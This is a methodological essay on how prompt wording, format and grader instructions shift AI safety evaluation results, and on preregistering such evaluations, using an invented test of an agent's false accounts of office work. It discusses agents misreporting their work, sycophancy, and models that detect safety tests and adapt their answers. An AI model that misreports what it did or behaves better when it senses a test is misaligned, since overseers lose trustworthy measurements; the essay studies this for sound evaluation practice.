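### Rewording and reformatting safety tests

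The experiment by Zhou and colleagues also shows how much a paraphrase changes the overall result of a safety test. For three of the five models, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer fell by less than two percentage points. For GPT-4o it rose from 5.4% to 7.0%, and for DeepSeek-V3 it fell from 18.9% to 13.8%. No single form of the requests produced the highest share of unsafe answers for every model.

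These totals are fairly stable, but the responses to many individual requests changed with the wording. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other. Chance does not explain this, because when the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times at a temperature of zero, no verdict changed. The models also answered 6% to 18% of harmless requests in the original form but refused them in another. Rewording therefore changes some verdicts in each direction, so the total can stay the same even when individual verdicts change.

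The paper's title claims that a single standard prompt underestimates the danger, which is true of the worst case but not of the average. An attacker can try five wordings, and trying more wordings can only reveal more unsafe answers. But across the five models, the original wording drew unsafe answers to 12.4% of requests on average, about the same as the Chinese translation and more than the other three forms. The average is the relevant measure for evaluators who want to know how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and this experiment gives them no reason to think that the original wording underestimates it.

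*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a newer study of how models choose what to protect, found even less change. One of its prompts, for instance, asks whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. As a check, the researchers paraphrased 262 of their prompts, gave both versions to four models, and detected no statistically reliable change in the models' choices. They accepted only paraphrases that kept the meaning and constraints of the task, and they warn that other rewordings might still have an effect.

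Larger shifts appear when the format changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the preregistered study of how scaffolds affect measured safety, tested six models from early 2026. Its map-reduce scaffold splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a "worker"), and combines the answers. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points under this scaffold. The most obvious explanation was that dividing up the work makes models less safe.

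David Gringras, who ran the study, then traced what each worker had received. Most of the tests were multiple choice, but the scaffold had dropped the answer options when it split up the questions, so the workers had been answering open-ended questions. Only 8 of 423 recorded worker prompts showed signs of answer options. When Gringras put the options back, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered about 91% of its loss on a sample of 200 questions, three other models recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

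In an earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The revised paper more cautiously calls lost options a plausible explanation for part of the decline. That reading is better because the recovery varied so much between models. In either case, a change that nobody considered a prompt change had altered the model's input.

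Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats directly, using 220 matched questions and five models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of good answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the share rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. The best-scoring model on the sycophancy test also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

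Another experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* changed only the wording of the scaffold's instruction to the model to review its answer. The wording ranged from neutral to an aggressive demand to look for bias, and the number of calls stayed the same. Compared with passing the answer through without review, the aggressive wording lowered accuracy on 300 BBQ questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22 points for Mistral Large 2. Under pressure to avoid bias, the models tended to reply that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it; they had not become more prejudiced. Gringras reports these results as descriptive because the analysis departed from its registered protocol.

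### Whether the model changes or only its score

Rewording a prompt can change the measured result either because the model behaves differently or because the scoring method misses the same behaviour in a new form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature.

Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with older, rigid methods and with a second model as judge. The rigid methods either search the output for an exact answer or ignore the written response and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. The judge reads the response and decides whether it means the same as the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points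 across the twelve templates under rigid scoring and half a point with the judge. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Their strongest evidence comes from mathematics questions, where the rule-based scorer could detect that two differently written expressions were equal and was about as stable as the model judge. This suggests that the problem is scorers that miss correct answers, and that a good set of rules is as useful as a model.

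*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how their software read the answers and to limits on output length. Gringras nearly published a 48-point gap that came from a bug in the code that extracted answers. Using keywords to detect refusals, as many studies do, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

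The scoring explanation also weakens the evidence on format. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by extraction and open-ended ones with a model, so the gaps of 5 to 20 points combine any effects of format and scoring. The forum post gave the gap on BBQ as 16.2 points, but the revised paper gives 4.8, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed the same.

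Even so, wording had some effect in Hua and colleagues' study. They had people check a sample of answers, and in 73% of the questions the answer was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. They take this as a sign of stability, but in the other 27% the wording changed whether the model was right, and this happened in 48% of a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. As with the harmful requests, individual answers changed while the totals barely moved. Their questions also have correct answers, and a test of whether an agent gives a false account of office work does not have them in the same sense. A model that can answer a question correctly is likely to do so under any wording, but whether an agent admits to skipping a check could easily depend on how the prompt describes the user.

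When a model grades the responses, the wording of its grading instructions can also change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses using twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of responses graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1 (2.1 points before rounding). The average range across the six models was 13.4 points, and most of it remained when Zhang compared only instructions with the same structure and framing.

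Much of this variation came from copyright requests, where the share of responses graded harmful varied by 39.6 points, compared with no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm is often debatable, and the graders' instructions evidently influenced the verdict. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so nobody knows which version of the instructions was most accurate. Whether an account is false can also be debatable, as with the agent that wrote "all checks should pass", so the invented evaluation could be closer to the copyright case than to the others.

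The studies suggest that Hua and colleagues are right about the very large swings in older work, but that results remain somewhat sensitive to wording even with good scoring. Grading the stored transcripts again helps evaluators only if the new prompt changed how the grader read the responses, and not what the agent did.

### How large an effect a mid-study rewording could have

The measured effects vary widely. Each row of the table gives the smallest and largest shifts among the models or tests in the study.

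| What changed | Shift in the measured rate, in percentage points | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmful request, paraphrased | 0.3 to 5.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice safety questions, made open-ended and scored differently | 4.8 to 19.6 | *Safety Under Scaffolding* |
| An instruction to review answers, made aggressive about bias | 2.3 to 22.0 | *Safety Under Scaffolding* |
| Grading instructions, reworded with the same structure and framing | 2.1 to 20.1 | Zhang |

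Evaluators can't apply these figures directly to the invented evaluation, because a rate of 5% can't fall by 20 points. Relative changes are a better guide. The paraphrases in the first row changed the rate of unsafe answers by about 4% to 30% of its original value. The upper figure is based on few cases, since it comes from GPT-4o's rise from 20 unsafe answers to 26.

Suppose a paraphrase of the registered prompt lowers the agent's true rate by 30%, from 5% to 3.5%. The chance of a pass rises from 3.6% to about 35% if the evaluators use the new wording for all 400 scenarios, and to about 13% if they switch halfway. If a paraphrase instead raised a good model's true rate by 30%, from 3% to 3.9%, the model's chance of passing would fall from 58% to 22%.

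A mid-study correction is also rarely just a paraphrase. Evaluators usually reword a prompt because something in it is wrong or unclear, so the new version tells the agent something different. Deleting a false statement that the agent has a calendar tool changes the task, and *When Protection Overrides Consequences* would have excluded such an edit from its comparison. The reworded review instruction in the table is closer to a mid-study correction, and with that same edit one model lost 2 points and another lost 22. Evaluators therefore have little basis for predicting how a correction will affect the model they are testing from how it affected a different one.

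The result also depends on which scenarios the evaluators reword. Suppose the first run gives 15 false accounts, and a new wording would make 8 of those truthful but produce 8 new false accounts in other scenarios. If the evaluators reword all 400 scenarios, the total stays at 15 and the model fails. If they reword only the 15 that went wrong, they see the 8 improvements and none of the new failures. The count drops to 7 and the model passes easily, even though the new wording doesn't change its overall rate of false accounts.

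Researchers cannot show that a switch in wording was harmless by comparing the results before and after it. With 200 scenarios in each half and rates near 5%, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points, so a real drop from 5% to 3.5% would be too small to detect reliably. They would need roughly 2,800 scenarios under each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

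## Writing a plan that covers foreseeable changes

Evaluators can rarely show afterwards that a wording change was harmless, so they should decide in advance which changes they will allow. They start by stating exactly what they are measuring, then pilot the test, freeze the materials, register them, and write rules for handling what may go wrong.

### Choosing the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. "How often the agent gives false accounts" isn't exact enough, because the rate depends on the prompt. The invented evaluation could have any of three estimands, and each permits different changes to the prompt.

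| Estimand | What the evaluators run | Prompt changes that fit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate under one fixed prompt | The registered prompt in all 400 scenarios | None, except restoring the registered text if the software garbled it |
| Average rate over a registered set of prompts | Eight wordings, each in 50 randomly chosen scenarios | None; the evaluators report every wording, including any they come to dislike |
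| Highest rate found by a search with a fixed budget | Up to 50 prompts on practice scenarios, then the worst one on the 400 | Any change until the budget runs out, and none after that |

Suppose the agent's true rate is 2% under seven of the eight wordings and 10% under the eighth. If the fixed prompt is one of the seven, the agent passes about 94% of the time. If the evaluators use the whole set, its average rate is 3% and it passes about 58% of the time. If a search finds the eighth wording, the agent will almost certainly fail. These results correspond to different estimands, so a team that leaves the estimand open can pick the result it prefers.

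A fixed prompt suits a product that always runs with the same system prompt. Averaging results over several prompts is better when many customers will write their own. It also addresses the common complaint that any single preregistered prompt is arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of prompts and the rule for combining their results. Averaging reduces the effect of a faulty prompt. If one wording in eight doubles the rate from 3% to 6%, the average rises only to about 3.4%.

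The choice of prompts is part of the estimand. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, asked models whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. To check the result, they translated the question into ten languages and had a model write ten variants with other goods and settings, plus ten more meant to change the answer. An average over the ordinary variants is a different quantity from an average over the adversarial ones.

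The estimand should also specify the conditions the agent works under. In an earlier example, some prompts listed a calendar tool as available, but the scaffold didn't supply it. If the estimand is the rate of false accounts when every tool works, the missing calendar is a fault, and the evaluators should supply the tool and leave the prompt unchanged. If it is the rate in offices where tools sometimes fail, they can leave the calendar out. If the plan doesn't specify the conditions, either choice is defensible, and the evaluators will choose after seeing which one lets the model pass.

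### When the aim is to find the strongest prompt

A test of dangerous capability might measure whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. An attacker would try other prompts if the first one failed, so the model's success rate under a fixed prompt would understate the danger. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompting, tools and scaffolds improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

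In such a test, evaluators are therefore meant to rewrite the prompt after a disappointing result. Instead of registering a fixed prompt, they register who will search for prompts, which techniques the searchers may use, and how many prompts they will try. The search budget should match the attacker the evaluators have in mind, because malicious actors differ in skill, expertise and computing power, as AISI notes.

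Evaluators should also commit to using the whole search budget. Each extra attempt is another chance to find dangerous behavior in a bad model, so evaluators who want a pass will be tempted to stop early.

The winning prompt's score during the search will usually be too high. Suppose evaluators try ten prompts on 50 practice scenarios each, and every prompt has a true rate of 5%. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten observed rates will average about 10% by chance. UK AISI avoids this overestimate by using separate tasks for the search and the final test.

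The goal of the search also needs a measurable definition. Carro and colleagues reconstruct an older study in which researchers looked for prompts that would raise GPT-3's share of false statements from 30% to above 70%. The prompts also had to be reasonably diverse, but the researchers had no measure of diversity. An outsider could therefore check whether the prompts met the 70% target but not whether they were diverse enough.

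### Running a pilot and recording its history

Evaluators use a pilot to develop the prompts and procedure, and they keep its data separate from the data that answer the research question. For the invented evaluation, they might write 40 extra scenarios for the pilot. If a fault affects 5% of scenarios, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 40 will have it, but the chance falls to 33% if the fault affects only 1%. To find rarer faults, the evaluators can have a script open every file and call every tool named in all 400 scenarios. The script never calls the model, so it reveals nothing about the outcome.

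Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Trying fifteen wordings before registering one is not misconduct, but the researcher may have chosen the wording that gave the expected result, which Vaccaro says can increase the risk of a false positive.

In the invented evaluation, suppose the team picks the wording that produced the fewest false accounts in the pilot, then runs it on 400 fresh scenarios. An agent that gives false accounts 5% of the time under that wording still has only a 3.6% chance of passing, so the stated error rate is correct. But the wording is no longer typical, and readers need the pilot history to recognise that it would be too optimistic to assume the agent behaves as well under other sensible prompts.

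Pilot runs should also stay out of the final count. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a test of an autonomous research system, the researchers ran a pilot, then registered five further runs that would count and ruled out excluding or repeating any run after seeing its result. When three of the five had finished, they changed the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change, but it was a deviation, not an amendment, because they already knew the pilot's result. Any total that includes the pilot is exploratory.

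### Setting the freeze point

The freeze point is the recorded moment after which prompts, code and settings may change only through the deviation procedure. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* registered a SHA-256 hash of every file in its system. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. Evaluators who must keep their scenarios secret, for example so that companies don't train future models on them, can publish the hashes at the freeze and the files later. Anyone can then check that the two match.

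*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, saved each plan as a single commit (a recorded version) in git, a program that tracks changes to files, and uploaded it before running the model on the held-out data. The upload matters because a commit's date comes from the author's own computer, and the author can set it to anything. A public registry such as OSF provides an independent date. The final version of a plan should also be easy to recognise. One of the study's plans still has "DRAFT" in its header, and only a note in the appendix tells readers that it is final.

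### What to put in the registration

Vaccaro's template lists the details to register for an experiment on AI agents. Researchers give the model's exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". If they reach the model through a provider, they add the version of the interface and the date of access. If they run it themselves, they give the hash of its weights and say how they compressed it. They list the sampling settings and the limits on output length, time and retries.

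Researchers include every prompt word for word in the plan, along with system messages and worked examples, because others can't repeat a test exactly from a paraphrase. If a model grades the outputs, they also register its version and instructions, and say what they will do if the grading model refuses to answer or graders disagree. Finally, they declare that they have not begun collecting data.

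The template also has room for staged rules, which specify in advance how researchers will respond to a result. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens (word fragments) of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

The invented evaluation should not copy that example, though. If its evaluators switched to harder scenarios because the pilot produced few false accounts, they would raise the rate, and the 5% limit would apply to a different set of tasks. In a test of how often a model misbehaves, the triggers should not depend on the misbehaviour.

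### Five rules for the invented evaluation

The evaluators register these rules along with the prompts. They also agree not to grade any run until all 400 are complete, so nobody knows the count while there are still faults to repair.

| Problem | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled prompt | The text sent to the agent differs from the registered prompt by at least one character | Stop and repair the software. Set aside the affected runs ungraded and run those scenarios again |
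| Broken scenario | Before the first run, the checking script cannot open a file or call a tool that a prompt names | Repair the file or tool and leave the prompt alone. If the script fails again, use the next scenario from a numbered reserve list of 40 |
| Invalid output | After any reruns that the plan allows, there is no final message or the grader gives no verdict | Add up the false accounts (*f*) and the invalid outputs (*i*). The model passes if *f* + *i* is at most 12 and fails if *f* is at least 13. Otherwise there is no verdict |
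| Unreliable grader | Two people score 100 randomly drawn transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a third settles their disagreements. The grader differs from them on three or more | The same people score all 400 transcripts under the registered instructions, and their verdicts replace the grader's |
| Changed model | A response carries an identifier other than the registered one | Stop and discard that run. Resume only with the registered snapshot. If it is unavailable for 14 days, end without a verdict |

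The rule for invalid outputs is stricter than the one in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). That paper reruns an invalid output once, excludes it if it fails again, and discards the model's results if more than half of its outputs are invalid. Its rule is precise enough for an outsider to apply but would be risky in a safety test. If 100 of the 400 outputs were invalid and the other 300 contained eight false accounts, the upper bound would be about 4.8% and the model would pass, although nobody would know what it did in a quarter of the scenarios. The rule in the table would give no verdict in that case.

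The grader rule requires people to check a sample regardless of whether the model is passing or failing. This prevents the bias in the earlier example of the agent that wrote "all checks should pass", where the evaluators reread doubtful cases only because the model had failed.

A team can test the rules by giving an outside colleague a copy, along with an invented log of faults. If the colleague and the team would handle any entry differently, the wording is too loose.

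The plan should also state how a deviation affects the conclusions. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares handwritten instructions with prompts found by software, includes a preregistered study with a very strict plan. The plan named the exact graphics card and driver. The researchers could change these once before the first replication call, which they did, and any later change would have stopped the run. If they recorded any deviation, every claim became "descriptive only". They recorded one, so the paper gives no verdict for that study.

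This rule is easy to apply, and the researchers followed it even though it worked against them. But it treats trivial deviations the same as serious ones, which gives a less scrupulous team a reason not to record the trivial ones. A better rule would remove only the claims that a deviation could have affected.

### Changes after registration in PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases in their PREP-Eval protocol.

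| Phase | What the evaluators do | Registration and permitted changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goals and objectives | Define the purpose, the target and the criteria for success | |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose the methods and specify the analysis | |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and circulate it for comment | Register the plan (step 3.2) |
| 4. Data collection | Set up the test, run pilots, then collect and clean the data | Adjust the protocol after pilots (4.1) |
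| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check it | Revise the analysis after the first exploration (5.1) |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Interpret the results and review the process | Register the final report, with all deviations (6.4) |

In this protocol, the pilot comes after registration, so evaluators should expect to change the registered plan. Changing it does no harm if they leave the pilot data out of the results and file the revised plan before the main runs.

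The permission at step 5.1 weakens the test. Carro and colleagues tell evaluators to plot performance and safety patterns, look for anomalies, and then revise the analysis or the rules for excluding data if they see a need, documenting their reasons. Suppose the 400 scenarios cover eight types of task, with 50 of each, and the grader finds 15 false accounts. The evaluators notice that five came from scheduling tasks and exclude those 50 scenarios as unrepresentative. That leaves 10 false accounts in 350 scenarios and an upper bound of about 4.8%, so the model passes. But if 15 false accounts fall at random among eight types of task, at least one type will have five or more about 22% of the time. The evaluators may have excluded the scheduling scenarios because of a coincidence, and documenting their reasons doesn't restore the 3.6% error rate.

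Step 5.3 raises the same problem, because it lets evaluators refine their estimates if the uncertainty turns out to be too high. Carro and colleagues consider deviations "completely acceptable" if evaluators explain them clearly. They are right to require disclosure, but the revised analysis is still exploratory. Evaluators can hide the grader's verdicts during a first look at the data and still find duplicate records, crashed runs and missing files.

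Carro and colleagues tried the protocol on six cases, five based on existing studies and one hypothetical. The cases show that the steps fit many kinds of evaluation, but they don't show whether teams that adopt the protocol make fewer undisclosed changes.

### Registering in stages

In multi-stage registration, researchers register one part of a study, learn from it, and register the next part before collecting its data. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* has six plans for five models. The researchers froze each plan before they had any held-out results for the model it covered, and used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones.

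Each plan can therefore support a confirmatory result for its own model. A count of how many models passed would be harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the later pass marks after seeing the earlier results. They also edited one plan after freezing it, to withdraw a pass mark for Google's Gemma. The appendix describes this edit as changing no number, but it affects what readers can conclude, because the pass mark determines whether a result counts as a pass.

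Registering in two stages would suit the invented evaluation. Before writing any scenarios, the evaluators would register the estimand, the decision rule and the method for choosing scenarios. After the pilot, they would register the exact prompts, code and settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, has a checklist item for the earlier stage. The item covers whether the developers publicly registered their design, including the criteria for selecting tasks, before they built the evaluation or finished developing it. Registering early matters because a team that tries out scenarios on the model while writing them could keep the ones in which the model behaves honestly, and freezing the set afterwards would not reveal that selection.

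### Objections to preregistering at all

According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration helps when runs are so cheap. This view is reasonable for their kind of research, which uses models as stand-ins for people and compares the results to economic theory or a pilot study. Other researchers must then confirm the results with real people, which should expose any false result produced by a search over prompts. Horton and colleagues say that the behaviour of the models themselves is not their focus.

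A safety evaluation studies the model's behaviour. A company may release a model because it passed, without running another experiment that could show the result was luck. Vaccaro adds that researchers who pool published studies now widely register their plans, even though repeating such an analysis takes almost no effort. They register because they could otherwise choose which studies to include after seeing how each choice changes the answer.

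Vaccaro points out that rerunning published code doesn't reveal the unpublished versions of a test. Others argue that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can then rerun it. Suppose the evaluators tried five system prompts and published the one with the lowest rate. If that prompt lowers the rate, every rerun will confirm the pass. If the pass was luck, a rerun on the same 400 scenarios at a temperature of zero may largely repeat it. To detect either problem, outsiders would have to write new prompts and scenarios, which reviewers seldom have time to do. They may also lack access to the model, since evaluators often test models before release.

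A harder objection is that researchers can search for a prompt first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes the pilot history and a declaration that data collection has not begun to guard against this, but both depend on researchers' honesty. Thomas and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard: register the procedure now and run it on the next suitable model to be released, so that researchers can't tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

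They tested the idea on tasks where the right answer was no effect. In one, models compared two days of a food diary and said which had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so the researchers counted a setup as "hacked" if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of its answers. Of 44 hacked combinations of model and setup, 32 (73%) did not produce the false effect on the next model. On a second task, 17 of 23 (74%) did not.

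The 73% is less impressive than it looks. On the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) reached the 53% threshold. The hacked setups reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, hardly more often than setups in general. Most had probably crossed such a low threshold by chance, and a new set of diaries might have shown this just as well as a new model did.

Waiting for the next model also wouldn't help the invented evaluation, because its verdict concerns one particular snapshot. The evaluators could get similar protection by having another team write the 400 scenarios and hand them over only after the freeze. They could then tune the prompt freely before the freeze without fitting it to the scenarios used for the verdict.

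The remaining objection is that planning takes too much work. Carro and colleagues reply that more is lost when an expensive run produces data that can't answer the question, though they advise against using their protocol when timelines are very short. UK AISI, by contrast, preregisters partly because its staff often have little time with a model before release.

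## Deciding whether to fix a prompt after data collection has begun

The hypothetical evaluation's registered rules cover only the faults its researchers foresaw. If a different fault turns up partway through the 400 scenarios, the researchers must decide whether to correct the prompt and which data will then count. Leaving the prompt alone may not be the safe choice. Claesen and colleagues, whose audit found many undisclosed changes in psychology studies, still write that strictly following a deficient plan would be "bad statistical judgement".

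### What a change does to the estimand

A small edit can change the estimand. In the table, the estimand is assumed to be the rate of false accounts under one fixed prompt, in an office where every tool works.

| Change | Example | Does the estimand stay the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair a mechanical fault | A template leaves the customer's name blank, and the evaluators restore it | Yes, if the repair produces what the plan described |
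| Remove an ambiguity | "Confirm that the report is complete" becomes "Check whether the report is complete" | No |
| Change the output format | The prompt now asks for a closing section headed "Report" | No, unless the evaluators change only the software that reads the output |
| Strengthen elicitation | The prompt now says "Do whatever it takes to finish" | No; this fits only a registered search for the worst prompt |
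| Make the scenario less recognisable as a test | Realistic names replace "Test User 1" | No, though the new rate may be closer to what the evaluators want to know |

A mechanical repair makes the test match its own description. A missing tool is harder to fix than a missing name. Supplying the tool, as in the calendar example, keeps the registered wording, but sometimes the evaluators can only delete the sentence that mentions it.

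Removing an ambiguity from a prompt is usually not harmless, even if it seems to be. An agent told to "confirm that the report is complete" might check the report or simply tell the client that it is finished. If the agent tells the client without checking, the grader records that the agent gave a false account, and an evaluator could fairly blame the prompt. But real users write ambiguous instructions too, and clearer wording also reminds the agent to do the check.

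Evaluators usually want a new output format because their software can't find something, such as a final message that the agent saved to a file. They should change the software first, because that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour and works on transcripts they already have. Asking for a section headed "Report", by contrast, may make the agent account for its work more carefully.

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, so "Do whatever it takes to finish" is a reasonable instruction to try in a capability test. In the hypothetical evaluation, however, it would pressure the agent in a way the preregistered plan never mentioned.

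Evaluators may also find that the agent suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a second-hand news report. The report warns that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal the test.

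More realistic scenarios would therefore probably come closer to measuring everyday behaviour, but because they are different scenarios, the evaluators should register them as a new study. A team that wants a pass may be tempted to leave the clues in, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Changing a few customer names will also do little if other details, such as inconsistent tool responses, still reveal the test.

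### How a deviation can lower or raise severity

Lakens (2024) argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that researchers shouldn't treat every deviation as a problem. Lakens judges a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. Severity is how likely the test was to expose a claim as false if it was false. Validity is, roughly, whether the evidence bears on the question the researchers asked.

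The invented evaluation tests the claim that the model's true misreporting rate is below 5%. The test is severe because a model with a rate of exactly 5% would fail it about 96% of the time. In the earlier example, 60 scenarios were missing files, so only the other 340 could produce a false account. A model that misreports in 5% of those has a 13% chance of passing, instead of 3.6%. Supplying the files is a deviation that makes the test more severe.

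Rewriting the prompt after each bad result makes the test less severe, because a bad model gets more chances to pass. Some changes make the test more valid but less severe. For example, if evaluators delete a false statement from the prompt after seeing a high count, the new result describes the right conditions, but readers can rely less on its error rate.

Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the preregistration, missing information, violated assumptions and false auxiliary hypotheses. All five could arise in the invented evaluation, but not all of them call for a new prompt.

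An unforeseen event might be a supplier withdrawing the email tool halfway through the runs. The evaluators should try to replace the tool before they change the prompt. An error in the plan, such as a sentence about a tool the team had already removed, was there from the start. Correcting it is reasonable, but someone could have caught it earlier, so readers will want to know how it was found. The plan is missing information if, for example, the registered prompt has a space for today's date and nobody specified which date to use. The evaluators can then pick one date for all 400 scenarios without looking at any output.

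The upper bound in the invented evaluation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If 40 of them turn out to be near-copies of each other, the assumption is false, and the evaluators should correct the analysis without changing the prompt.

An auxiliary hypothesis is a background assumption that must be true for the result to bear on the main question. One such assumption here is that the agent treats the office as real. If it keeps wondering who is testing it, the assumption is false, and a low count is weaker evidence of how it behaves at work. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues that preregistrations should include such assumptions. The evaluators could register this one, a check on it, such as the share of transcripts in which the agent mentions a test, and what they will conclude if that share is high. Otherwise they may notice the problem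 only when they dislike the result.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that nobody can judge the severity of a test if its plan permits deviations. Like the forking-paths argument, this objection relies on the fact that an error rate depends on what researchers would have done with different data.

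Rubin takes an example from Lakens. A researcher plans to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that the groups have equal variance. The sample suggests they don't, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't need that assumption. The switch is sensible and isn't motivated by wanting a particular result. But over many samples the researcher would sometimes use one test and sometimes the other, and Rubin says that this alone raises the error rate.

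Other samples would bring other surprises, each of which could justify another sensible change. Rubin uses the formula given earlier for trying *k* prompts, but with *k* as the number of tests. Nobody knows *k* here, so Rubin concludes that the error rate is unknown, as it would be without a preregistration. The objection applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have changed the plan if something had gone wrong. Rubin estimates from audits in five fields that about three-quarters of preregistered studies contain a deviation, so most researchers seem to treat their plans as adjustable.

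If Rubin is right, evaluators can't calculate the chance that a plan letting them "correct prompt errors as they arise" will pass a bad model. Banning corrections would make that chance calculable but leave some tests invalid, and Rubin accepts that researchers have to trade a known error rate against valid tests.

Rubin also argues that preregistration doesn't help under Karl Popper's account of severity. For Popper, a test is severe if the hypothesis predicts something that would otherwise be improbable, however the researcher chose the test. His account relies on criticism from other scientists to deal with bias. That may work for theories that rival teams test for years, but a company may release a model based on one evaluation. Rubin allows that preregistration can be useful in industrial quality control, where testers understand their procedure and know the consequences of errors. A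 safety evaluation with a pass mark has much the same purpose, but testers understand its procedure far less well, so Rubin's exception applies only in part.

### Answers to the objection

According to Rubin, Lakens proposes that readers ask which other analyses would have been defensible and whether they give the same result. For a prompt fix, this means reporting the results under both the original and corrected wordings. Rubin correctly replies that the proposal ignores what the researchers would have done with other samples. Comparing the two results can show how much this correction mattered, but not how readily the team would have made a different one with another sample.

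In a blog post from July 2024, before Rubin's paper came out, Lakens complained that critics of preregistration contradict one another and rarely collect data to test their claims. That complaint doesn't address this objection, which is about how to calculate an error rate. Lakens did not expect to write more on the subject.

A better answer comes from work by Deborah Mayo, the philosopher whose account of severity both of them use, and the statistician David Cox. In their view, the reason for a change matters. Researchers who switch to a logarithmic scale because it gives a smaller p-value have to adjust for having had a choice, but not if they switch because the data fit a straight line better on that scale. Rubin discusses this work and asks what happens when the new analysis both fits better and gives the more favourable result, since readers then have to guess at the motive.

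When evaluators correct a prompt after a bad score, usually the prompt was broken and the correction also helps the model pass, so readers have to guess which reason led to the change. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the scores sealed until they have decided whether to correct the prompt. They might still suspect that a correction will help the model, but they can't be reacting to its score.

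Mayo has also suggested calculating the error rate only for the experiment the researchers actually ran. Rubin answers that researchers repeating that experiment would encounter their own surprises, so the number of possible changes is still unknown.

I think the formula is where Rubin's argument is weakest for this purpose.

It gives the chance of at least one false positive when researchers run all *k* tests. Researchers who run only one test per sample reach that figure only if they always end up with the test that gives a false positive whenever there is one. If the choice of test is unrelated to the outcome, the error rate doesn't rise. For example, if a bad model has a 3.6% chance of passing with either of two prompts and evaluators toss a coin to choose between them, its overall chance is still 3.6%. The same is true of 50 prompts. Not knowing the number of possible corrections therefore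 does no harm, as long as none of them depends on the score.

Rubin is right about corrections that depend on the score, unless the plan limits them. If the plan allows only one restart, on a full set of new scenarios, a bad model's total chance of passing is at most about 7%. Devezer and colleagues (2021) take a compatible view in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, writing that a deviation can save researchers from a flawed procedure or add data-dependent choices that invalidate the inference if the analysis ignores them.

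### Five questions, in order

Evaluators who find a defect partway through can work through these questions before they edit anything.

1. Did they find the defect without seeing any scores? If so, they can file an amendment and the result can still be confirmatory. If anyone involved has seen scores, or has read enough transcripts to guess them, they will need fresh scenarios.
2. Would they have fixed it if the result had been the opposite? People are poor judges of this in their own case. They can describe the defect to a colleague who doesn't know the count and let that person decide. If the colleague would leave the prompt alone, they should finish the run and report the defect.
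3. Does the fix apply to every condition? It should cover all the scenarios and, in a comparison, all the models. A correction made only where the model did badly can improve the score without improving the test.
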